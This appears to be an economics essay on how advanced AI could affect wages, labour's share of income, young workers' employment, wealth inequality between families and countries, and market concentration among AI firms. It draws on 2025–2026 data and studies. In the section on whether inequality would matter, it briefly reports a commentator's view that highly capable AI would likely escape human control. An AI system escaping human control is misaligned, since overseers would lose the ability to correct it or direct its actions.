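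Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that wages after the collapse are a little over a third of their initial level, while the economy in the baseline AGI scenario then grows by 18% a year. In the bout of automation scenario, investment eventually catches up and makes workers scarce again, much as Allen thought it did in Victorian Britain. Nobody knows which of these task distributions is right. It depends on whether some human work will always be too complex for machines, however much they improve, or whether there is a limit to how difficult a task a brain can do. Korinek and Suh justify the second assumption by pointing to the brain's finite computing capacity.

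How far wages would collapse is also uncertain. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell criticises Korinek and Suh's calculation of where wages would settle if machines could fully replace people. They fitted a production function to today's economy, then raised the substitutability of capital for labour to its maximum while keeping the weight on capital fixed. Keeping a different combination of the numbers fixed could give almost any wage, and Trammell says he confirmed with Korinek that there was no particular reason for the choice. This uncertainty doesn't remove the crowding effect that causes the fall.

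Korinek and Suh's wage collapse and Restrepo's result that total wages end up higher can both hold, because they use different starting points. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the final wage equals the wage in a world without any automation, which is consistent with Restrepo's proof. Workers lose the extra pay they earned while machines could do much of the work but workers were still needed. People alive today have that extra pay, so they would experience the collapse as a real loss.

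Korinek and Suh also find that wages can recover after full automation if AI speeds up research enough. Everything then becomes more productive, including human work, so wages grow again even though they remain tied to what a machine earns. Their version with workers of different abilities is less reassuring. If the hardest tasks can never be automated, a shrinking group of people who can do them earns more and more, while almost everyone else earns only what a machine earns.

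### Land, energy and other things that could run short

Trammell's forum post shows why fixed resources matter so much to wages. He argues that human wages need not fall even if a robot could do the same work with a little electricity, because electricity that can do valuable work might become expensive as buyers pay more for it. With enough robots, robot factories and everything else, an economy might get bigger, as it would if the population grew.

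That reasoning fails when a scarce resource cannot grow along with capital and labour. Suppose output is the square root of the sum of capital and labour, so that each addition contributes less than the one before. With one worker and no robots, the wage is 0.5. Adding robots equivalent to 99 workers lowers it to 0.05, because each worker, human or robot, now has much less of the scarce resource to work with.

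Matthew Barnett applies this to land and energy in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. If output depends on labour, capital and land with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and AI multiplies labour and capital by 1,000 while land stays fixed, output grows about 500 times and the wage halves. Better technology can offset this, and Barnett expects it to do so for some time. But he argues that physical limits must eventually slow technological progress, and that the growing number of AI workers would then keep pushing wages down.

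Before industrialisation, starvation set a lower limit on wages, because when workers died, pay rose for the survivors. AI workers don't need food, and if they use less energy than a person to do the same work, they could make farmland more valuable for computing than for growing food, until a person's wage no longer bought enough to eat. Barnett guesses, without using a model, that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These estimates cover only wages, and people could still live well on dividends or public benefits if they had them. Sen's account of Bengal explains why having such income matters.

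Economists often reply that people would still have a comparative advantage in some work, meaning that they would give up less other output by doing it than machines would. This principle shows that people and machines can both gain from trade, but it doesn't determine how much people would earn, which could be too little to live on.

Restrepo acknowledges that his imaginary zone without AGI has the same problem, because its workers would have to bid against the rest of the economy for land and energy. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI would also help to expand the supply of both. He adds that the combined total of wages and income from land would still rise, though workers who own no land might not share in that gain.

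The strength of this effect is hard to judge. Trammell considers it weak at present, because only a small share of today's output pays for natural resources. Korinek and Suh find that even a small share can matter eventually. When they let a fixed resource take 10% of income in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years instead of rising for ever, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarce. But that simulation leaves out technological improvements other than automation.

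Wages could also fall without any shortage of resources if capital moved away from the tools that help people work. Trammell imagines an economy with two sectors, one that uses only machines and one in which people work with tools. If machines become far more productive in the automated sector, investors put their money there instead of into tools, so each person works with less equipment and produces less. Wages can still rise in this economy if the technology that helps people improves quickly enough.

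### Will people keep paying for people?

The value of some goods, such as a live concert or a football match, depends on a person providing them, so machines may never be able to supply them. If people go on wanting these human-intrinsic goods, demand for them could keep the labour share high even after machines can do everything else.

Trammell makes the best case for this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), although he ends up rejecting it. He describes what a consumer gets out of machine-made goods, K, and human work, L, with the formula

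u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

This consumer cares little about human work, which can provide at most 1 unit of satisfaction, however much of it there is, while machine-made goods can provide up to 10. But the supply of human work is limited, while the number of machines can grow.

Prices depend on what one more unit is worth to the buyer, and someone who already has plenty of cars, clothes and food would rather have a concert ticket than more of the same goods. With L fixed at 1, another unit of human work is always worth about 0.37. Another unit of machine-made goods is worth 3.7 when K is 1, but only 0.07 when K is 5 and 0.0005 when K is 10. Spending on each is its value per unit times its quantity, so labour's share of total spending is about 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

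Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks performers are too narrow an example. In the same interview with Patel, he described a "relational sector" of jobs in which customers pay more because a person is involved. A machine might take over a doctor's paperwork and even the diagnosis, but patients might still pay for a person to explain the result and support them. Korinek and Suh describe a similar category, "nostalgic jobs", such as judges and priests, which a society might reserve for people. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after full automation became possible.

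In an experiment, Imas and his colleagues asked people how much of their own money they would pay for an art print, telling some that a person had made it and others that AI had. When there was only one copy, people valued the human print much more highly. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot and the price of the AI print did not change. Imas takes this to mean that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. The result also suggests that the premium for human work shrinks when the work is produced in bulk, and most people earn their living from work of that kind. Imas says nobody has the data on demand needed to tell how large the relational sector could become.

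Trammell expects the labour share to fall towards zero anyway, because human work won't be the only thing in short supply. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, uncluttered flight paths and patented products will be scarce too. Mining already makes up 1.2% of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%. Some machine-made goods might also stay valuable however many there are. A country at war wants more weapons than its enemy, and a rich person who wants to live longer or explore space may never feel they have enough capital.

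Human services also take up the customer's time. Most people would turn down a free ticket to a mediocre film because they would rather do something else that evening. If machines provide better and better ways to spend an evening, people may stop going to human performances, even free ones. The same could happen with human drivers or cooks once the automated version is better in every way except being human.

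Trammell's other main argument is that new products can draw spending away from human work. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors came up with other things to buy, such as cars and telephones. Coca-Cola's original drink likewise fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth because other firms kept inventing alternatives, even though its maker could limit the supply. Intelligent machines could invent new uses for machines much faster than people have.

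The Mongolian example shows that performers needn't take over an economy, but it is less useful for predicting what happens to labour as a whole, since people also made the cars and telephones. Trammell acknowledges that human minds and hands could until now do things that nothing else could, whereas after full automation people's work would be distinctive only because humans did it. He thinks this is a weak advantage, judging by how brands and traditional products have fared. Chess is one exception, since people spend more to watch human players than to watch programs that would easily beat them, and they may feel the same about many other things. Even if this kept labour's share of income high, most of that share might go to a few stars.

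### Would the labour share really reach zero?

In an earlier essay, Trammell and Patel expected labour's share of income to vanish. Brian Albrecht's reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), says he thinks such predictions confuse the claim that capital's share will rise with the claim that it will approach 100%. He finds a rise plausible. He argues that labour's share would fall to zero only if machines could replace people perfectly in everything or capital grew faster than labour forever.

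The worked example above suggests that labour would keep some value even if machines could replace it perfectly, contrary to his claim that it would be worthless however much capital there was. In the example's last row, machines are perfect substitutes and the wage is still 0.6. The labour share approaches zero there only because capital keeps growing, so that outcome depends on whether capital would actually do so.

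Investors keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover its loss of value and to reward them for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3% to 5% a year. The loss of value could be much larger for AI, because rapid progress makes last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, it has to earn at least 33% a year, no matter how much of it people have already built. Any shortage of land or energy would make that return harder to earn.

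In the worked example with s at 2, the return on capital starts at 40% a year and falls towards 16% as capital accumulates, assuming that a unit of output can become a unit of capital. The return investors need depends on how quickly machines go out of date. If they need 10%, they never stop investing, and labour's share shrinks towards zero. If they need 33%, they stop when there are about 2 units of capital, and labour's share settles at 51%.

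Albrecht's argument also applies to Restrepo's model, which assumes that computing grows without limit. But capital could still keep growing. Albrecht accepts that machines that build other machines could make replacements so cheap that obsolescence hardly mattered. Progress might also slow down once most of the useful inventions existed. In his middle scenario, capital takes 50%, 60% or even 70% of income, compared with 30% to 40% historically. There would still be wages for workers to live on and governments to tax, but most income would go to whoever owned the machines.

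## What do the labour data of 2025 and 2026 show?

Labour's share of income is already falling in the United States, though unemployment is low. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of what businesses outside farming produced in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November.

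These two facts are compatible, because labour's share falls when a firm's sales grow faster than its wage bill, even if the firm keeps all its staff. Something like this happened across American business in the year to the third quarter. Output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7% after inflation.

The Commerce Department's measure of the share is lower still. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that people, firms and the government earn from production. It totals about $33 trillion a year, so each percentage point is worth roughly $330 billion. If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 that employees received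 less than half.

The two measures differ in what they cover and in how they treat self-employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides workers' compensation by the value that nonfarm businesses add, in current dollars (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The Commerce figure covers the whole economy, including housing, where almost no income goes to employees because the accounts treat homeowners as earning rent from themselves. It also leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work, which the bureau estimates and counts as labour income. Both shares are at record lows, so the fall doesn't depend on which definition is used.

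### Few layoffs and few new jobs

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Revised figures for September and October lowered the job count by another 78,000. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the unemployment rate still fell by a tenth of a point because the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) shrank by about 178,000. If 41 of every 1,000 people in the labour force are looking for work and one gives up, the unemployment rate falls from 4.1% to 4.0%, although nobody has found a job.

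Economists disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that employers had run out of people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a "low hire, low fire" economy. Wage data seem to support Long's reading. If employers were desperate for staff, they would be bidding up pay, but hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by about 3.7%.

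The labour force shrank by a million people over the year. The reasons matter, but the headline figures don't separate people who retired from people who gave up after a long search for work.

The data show no sign of mass layoffs. New claims for unemployment benefits had recently dropped to their lowest level in decades. If AI is displacing people, it is mostly by leading employers to advertise fewer jobs, and a slowdown with some other cause would look much the same in the national totals.

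### Why has the share fallen?

Most of the decline in labour's share of business output came before modern AI. The share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 55.3% at the beginning of 2025 (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). That accounts for 8.6 of the 11.2 percentage points lost, and much of it came before 2010, over a decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

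However, the share fell by 2.6 points in the 18 months to the third quarter of 2026, about five times the average pace of the previous 25 years. AI can't have started the decline, but it might have helped to speed it up.

Inflation explains some of that speed. Labour's share is what firms pay workers per unit of output, divided by the price of that unit, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than labour cost per unit. In the second quarter of 2026, the share fell from 53.7% to 52.8%. Labour cost per unit rose at an annual rate of only 0.9%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reports that total output grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in current dollars but only 1.5% after inflation, which means that prices rose at a rate of about 6.4%. Over three months, the gap between price growth and labour cost growth would by itself lower the share by about 0.7 points. This estimate is rough, because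 the prices cover the whole economy and the labour costs cover only nonfarm business, but the gap accounts for most of the drop without any sudden replacement of workers by machines.

The third quarter looked more like the effect of automation. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked did not change. But quarterly productivity figures vary widely, and statisticians revise them heavily. Their first estimate for this quarter was 3.6%. Over the full year, productivity grew 2.4%, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. If AI were already doing a large part of the nation's work, growth for the year should be higher.

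Much of the income that workers didn't get went to profits. Corporate earnings reached 13.37% of GDP in the third quarter, after growing 23% in a year when GDP grew 6% in current dollars (EconoTimes, *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP*, 2026). This implies that they were about 11.5% of GDP a year earlier. These figures don't explain why profits are high.

In a speech in November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr reviewed possible explanations for the fall in labour's share of US national income. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), research points to technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. Barr said the decline began in 2001 and sped up after the pandemic.

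Barr said that changes in how income is recorded explain part of the fall, and that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. For example, a dentist who owns a practice does the same work whether she takes the proceeds as salary or as profit, but statisticians may record salary as labour income and profit as capital income.

Timing is part of the case that workers' weaker bargaining power explains their falling share of income. Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) lists weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad among the causes of the long decline, and mentions AI only as a potential recent one. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that employers briefly struggled to find staff during the pandemic, but that workers' position has worsened markedly since then. It also quotes Michael Feroli of JPMorgan,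 who found that the rate of return on capital moved to a higher level after the pandemic. A change that began around then is hard to blame on chatbots, which few firms used until 2023.

These causes are hard to separate because each can act through the others. An employee whose manager could plausibly replace her with software has less power to ask for a raise, even if the manager never replaces her. This would appear in statistics as weak bargaining power, even though AI caused it.

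AI could also hurt workers without replacing or threatening anyone. In October 2026 the economist Paul Krugman argued, in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, that investment in data centres crowds out sectors that employ more people. When one industry borrows and builds on an enormous scale, it generally pushes up interest rates and the cost of electricians, land and power, and other firms cancel projects that are no longer profitable. Once it is running, a data centre needs far fewer staff than a hotel or hospital that cost the same to build. Shifting investment from hotels and hospitals to data centres therefore reduces the demand for labour, whether or not the AI turns out to be useful.

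November's jobs report loosely fits this argument. Manufacturing, which Rainey says benefited from AI investment, added 13,000 jobs and construction added 8,000, while leisure and hospitality lost 31,000. But one month of sector figures is weak evidence. A proper test would have to show that the shrinking sectors lost jobs because borrowing or building costs rose, not because customers were short of money. Crowding out should also fade when the building boom ends, unlike displacement by AI itself.

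Whatever the cause, the fall in labour's share matters more when few people own capital. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half about 2%, according to the survey that Barr cited. Middle-class households live mainly on their pay. Krugman (2026) had argued in July, in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, that existing inequality of wealth and political influence would magnify the harm from AI.

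### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals reflect AI's effects along with everything else that affects the economy. To estimate AI's effects more closely, economists compare jobs in which AI could do much of the work with jobs in which it could do little. The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later.

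The researchers used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using earlier ratings of how far a language model could take over each task. Software development and customer service are among the more exposed occupations. They then compared employment across the groups within each age band.

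Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10%. The study's main result is that young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall.

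The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base salaries hardly diverged, although these records omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to distinguish occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to the model from those where they mostly work through the task with it. Young people's employment fell where handing over tasks was common, and each standard deviation more of it went with about 10% lower employment growth. Where people mainly used AI as a helper, there was no such decline, and workers over 40 did slightly better. This difference is the study's best evidence that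 AI itself is involved. A possible reason for it is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while making experience more useful.

The effect is still small for the economy as a whole. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be little more than 1% of the sample's employment. Total employment at these firms grew by 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no sign of widespread displacement and describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

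The hardest objection to answer is that education explains the gap. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, so the gap might reflect some other problem for graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. Before adjustment, employment of young workers grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points, which is only just distinguishable from chance. In the sample that starts in 2021, the difference shrinks to 6 points and is not distinguishable from chance.

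But if AI is good at what colleges teach, this adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The data can't be used to check this, because none of the least exposed occupations has many graduates to compare with. Exposed jobs also did worse among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which is evidence against a purely educational explanation. In those occupations, the gap extended to workers up to the age of 30.

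Another objection is that the exposed occupations were on an unusual path before ChatGPT existed. They boomed during the pandemic, when office work could continue from home, and gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020. Since then they have lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall look like the end of the boom, and by November 2022 the exposed occupations were roughly back where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The end of the boom doesn't explain the other 17 points, which they lost after that.

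Remote work might explain the employment gap. Many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home, and managers may be less willing to train beginners they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. In the payroll data, a similar adjustment reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, which may be why the results differ. Higher interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and it remains when technology firms are excluded.

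The comparison with national surveys is, to my mind, too easily overlooked.

In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, employment of young workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, a difference within the margin of error. The gap in the ADP sample over the same period was 13.2 points. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so new small companies may be hiring some of the young people they turn away. However, Tucker (2026) found a similar pattern by age and industry in government payroll records. The decline is therefore probably real, but the 19% figure probably overstates it for the country as a whole.

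Other researchers have also found little change in total employment. Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab reported in 2025 that AI-exposed jobs had seen no widespread decline (cited in Brynjolfsson and colleagues). In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys about chatbot use to official records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours in eleven exposed occupations. However, their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of work alone. Hyman and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California, which would be more serious than slow hiring.

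Many economists are nevertheless worried. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter urging institutions to act now, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs organised the letter, which is four sentences long and describes what AI "may" do over the next ten years, including the risk of large-scale job displacement and the opportunity for big gains in living standards. The letter is good evidence that well-informed people take the danger seriously, but it contains no data on whether displacement has begun, and an economist who has found no such effect so far could still sign it.

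### What would show that displacement is under way?

The clearest change would be a rise in dismissals of experienced workers in exposed occupations without a similar rise in other occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks monthly employment by age and exposure, so a gap that spread to older workers should show up fairly soon. There may already be a hint of this among workers aged 26 to 30. In the sample that starts in 2021, their employment grew by about 7 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. The difference is smaller and uncertain in the longer sample, and it vanishes after adjusting for education.

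If AI is displacing workers, pay in occupations exposed to AI would probably fall for new hires before it falls for existing staff, because wages often adjust slowly. In the national figures, displacement should appear as several years of unusually fast productivity growth while total hours worked stagnate or shrink. A drop in labour's share of income would be stronger evidence of displacement if it were concentrated in industries that use AI heavily and continued when inflation was low.

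None of this would prove that AI was the cause. Economists can get better evidence by comparing firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't, but the adopters may have been growing faster or planning cuts anyway. A firm may also stop hiring because it expects better AI next year, before it has adopted anything.

The most useful evidence of hardship would come from tracking individuals after they lose or fail to get a job exposed to AI. It would distinguish people who suffer a setback but find equally good work within a few months from those who leave the labour force and are no longer counted in the unemployment rate. Such studies take time. In 2025, Autor and his colleagues published one on workers hit by Chinese imports, about fifteen years after that competition had levelled off.

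## Who would own the wealth that AI produces?

If income keeps moving from workers to owners, what people can afford will depend more on what they own. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than their possessions are worth.

That figure comes from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel on how unequal a fully automated economy could become. They begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a large war intervenes. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, and they earn higher returns on what they save. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, America's largest university endowments earned more on each dollar than smaller ones did. Piketty attributed this to large funds being able to hire better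 managers and choose from more investments.

Trammell and Patel accept that the rich have these advantages, but they think the limited supply of workers used to hold the process back. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, so as rich people accumulated equipment, each piece earned less and wages rose. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, where machines are poor substitutes for people, raising capital from 1 unit to 100 cuts the owners' combined income from 0.4 to about 0.01.

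Most of the evidence contradicts Piketty's view that machines had been good substitutes for people for centuries, and that accumulation by the rich had therefore always widened the gap between rich and poor. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Piketty relied on evidence from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was unusually scarce and yet took a smaller share of income. Trammell and Patel suggest other explanations for the smaller share, including the strict regulation of capital in both countries at the time.

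Under full automation, a rich family could keep adding to its capital without driving down the return, because robots that need no human operators stay useful however many there are. Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate would then hold in the future, even though it was wrong about the past.

### From unequal wealth to unequal income

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the coefficient for wealth in the United States at 0.75, the same as if a quarter of the population shared all the wealth equally and everyone else had none. They first gave 0.83, from a bank's report that has since gone offline. For American income before redistribution, the coefficient is 0.42.

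When owners receive nearly all income, income becomes as unequal as ownership. If every household owned the same mix of assets in different amounts, the income coefficient would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. But poorer households tend to own assets that would be of little use in an automated economy. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots or computers, and little of its price is for land that might become scarce. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

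Company shares are more likely to benefit from automation, and most people own few or none.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Part of all household-owned public shares, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient for these shares would be 0.90. Ownership within the groups is also unequal, so the true figure is higher. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income coefficient might settle at around 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone from then on saved at the same rate and earned the same return. A country would reach that level if 5% of its people received all the income in equal shares. The highest coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

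The 0.95 is an illustration and assumes that governments do nothing new to redistribute income. In Albrecht's milder middle scenario, 60% of income goes to capital, and the coefficient is 0.9 for income from capital and 0.42 for wages. If the best-paid workers are also the biggest owners, the overall coefficient is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.42, or about 0.71. Inequality could therefore pass the South African record even if people still earned 40% of all income by working.

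Small savers also have little access to a growing part of corporate wealth. Private companies, whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by the time of the essay. Economists mainly attribute this to the growing importance of technology and know-how, which outsiders find hard to value and which a firm may not want to describe in public. Large investors can afford to investigate such firms. Successful young companies often grow fastest while still private, so their founders, early employees and large backers receive most of the gain.

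Ordinary investors do get some of this wealth indirectly. Anyone with Microsoft shares, for instance, owns a small part of OpenAI. AI might also make private firms easier to value, or make it cheaper to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel doubt that this would close the gap in returns completely, and note that firms go public partly to reach a wide pool of investors. If a few people owned nearly everything, firms would have little reason to pay for a stock-market listing to attract "everyone else's nickels".

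### How fortunes pull apart

Small differences in growth rates produce large differences in wealth over generations. A fortune of $1 million reaches about $29 million after 50 years if it grows by 7% a year, but about $11 million if it grows by 5%. The faster-growing fortune is then 2.6 times the size of the other, and after 100 years it is 6.6 times the size. Both families are far richer than when they started, even though the gap between them has grown.

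Families' wealth could diverge in this way even if AI gave all of them equally good investment advice. Suppose two families start with the same wealth and earn a return of 10% a year, but one reinvests nine-tenths of the return and the other reinvests half. Their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year, so after 50 years the thriftier family has 6.5 times as much as the other. If the return were 30%, it would have more than 140 times as much. Trammell and Patel expect returns under full automation to be many times higher than 5%, which would make saving far more profitable than it is today.

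At present, new fortunes keep displacing old ones. Founders with little money can become rich because their work is valuable, and young people can invest part of their wages. If AI replaced founders as well as employees, both ways of catching up would mostly disappear, and inheritance would matter much more. A family that spent its capital might never recover, since nobody in it could earn another fortune. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the rich to rely more on trusts that prevent heirs from spending too quickly. Charitable foundations could also keep growing. American law makes them spend 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation earning 30% would still grow quickly.

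All this depends on returns staying high as capital accumulates, and Albrecht's argument about obsolete hardware gives some reason to doubt that they will. It also depends on human owners keeping control of their capital, which several critics of the essay think unlikely.

### Why poor countries might stop catching up

Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries had many workers with little modern equipment, so importing machines and methods could raise output quickly. A country with a tenth of the rich world's income per person would catch up in about 80 years if its income per person grew by 5% a year and the rich world's grew by 2%.

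Cheap labour attracts investors only if factories need workers. When robots can staff a factory anywhere, its owner will still care about energy, taxes and transport, but will have no reason to prefer a place with low wages. Trammell and Patel, drawing on Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, conclude that countries' relative incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. The country in the example would remain at a tenth of the rich world's income, however fast both grew. Even if investors did build automated factories there, most of the income would go abroad unless local people owned the factories.

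Oil and minerals would help some countries. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf because energy is plentiful there. But natural resources generate only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

Poorer countries would completely stop catching up with richer ones only if nearly all work were automated, and until then AI might help them catch up faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run offline. Tools like this make people more productive, as imported machines did.

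### Would inequality matter if everyone had plenty?

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, considers the future that Trammell and Patel describe less likely and less alarming than they do. He argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that if robots could do every job, they could do so for everyone. People would then have all the food, clothing and services they wanted, and might not care who owned the robots.

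But being able to produce enough for everyone doesn't guarantee that everyone can buy it, as Sen's account of Bengal shows. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Dos Capital* that if labour income fell to zero, people without enough capital would starve unless somebody gave them money, however well markets worked. He adds that a very small tax would prevent this. If output per person grew tenfold, for example, a tenth of it would give everybody today's average income.

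Thompson also expects people to find new work. In 1810, 81% of working Americans were in agriculture, compared with about 1% two centuries later. Most of their descendants do jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, such as podcasting. However, people who left farming moved into work that machines couldn't do, whereas Trammell and Patel assume that machines could do any new jobs too. Thompson's argument therefore depends on his other claim, that people will always want things from other people. He says that anyone who expects envy to survive in a world of abundance should expect this preference to survive too. That is fair, but Trammell's doubts about human-intrinsic goods also apply here.

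Thompson's objection about property is harder to dismiss. He finds it odd to imagine such extraordinarily capable AI while people still control it and the property laws of 2025 still apply. He thinks AI would be more likely to escape human control, and that if it didn't, society's idea of property would change considerably. This makes it less plausible that the heirs of today's billionaires will own most of the world a century from now. But ownership might not become more equal, because the people with the most influence when the law changed could rewrite it in their own favour.

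Thompson suspects that Trammell and Patel are really troubled by comparison, since people with every comfort may still be unhappy that others have more. That doesn't bother Mowshowitz, who would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people owned galaxies. He cites a review of many studies, published in *Nature*, which found that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being. He worries instead that great wealth turns into power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who names three ways the rich might do this: tilting elections, paying bribes for pardons and buying news media. Graham used to reply that technology billionaires didn't behave like that. He now says he has seen all three, though he still thinks such behaviour is rare.

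Tom Holden, another critic whom Mowshowitz discusses, argues that people should care about unequal consumption, not unequal wealth. An owner who reinvests everything might live no better than her neighbours. This is a good reason to look at consumption when the concern is hardship. People suffer when their wages, savings and benefits don't cover what they need, which can happen at any level of inequality. But the frugal owner still decides which towns get factories and which newspapers survive, and wealth measures that influence better than consumption does.

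### Could a few companies control AI?

Wealth could also become concentrated in the companies that make AI. If every business needed AI and only one firm could supply it, that firm could charge almost as much as the AI was worth to its customers.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Training an advanced model is expensive, but answering one more question costs very little, so a firm's average cost falls as it spreads the training cost over more customers. The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argued in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that monopolies or small groups of firms already dominate parts of the AI supply chain.

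Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the training cost should be judged relative to the size of the market. They use rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and $13 billion in yearly revenue. On those numbers, one firm could serve all the customers for $6 billion, only slightly less than the $7 billion that two equal firms would spend, since each would have to train a model. If prices stayed the same, eight equal firms could share the market and still cover their costs.

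That number depends heavily on the fixed cost. If each firm had to spend $5 billion before serving anyone, the market could support only one. Goldstein and Salib's $1 billion covers a single training run, not the research behind it. They acknowledge that the leading companies are losing a lot of money, which they attribute mostly to spending on research and growth.

Goldstein and Salib argue more convincingly that the cost of catching up falls quickly. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, and compare this to a railway whose rivals could lay the same track for half the price eight months later. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a considerably better model for a little over $5 million, though that figure also leaves out research.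 Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a firm can spend far less if it accepts being slightly behind the leader.

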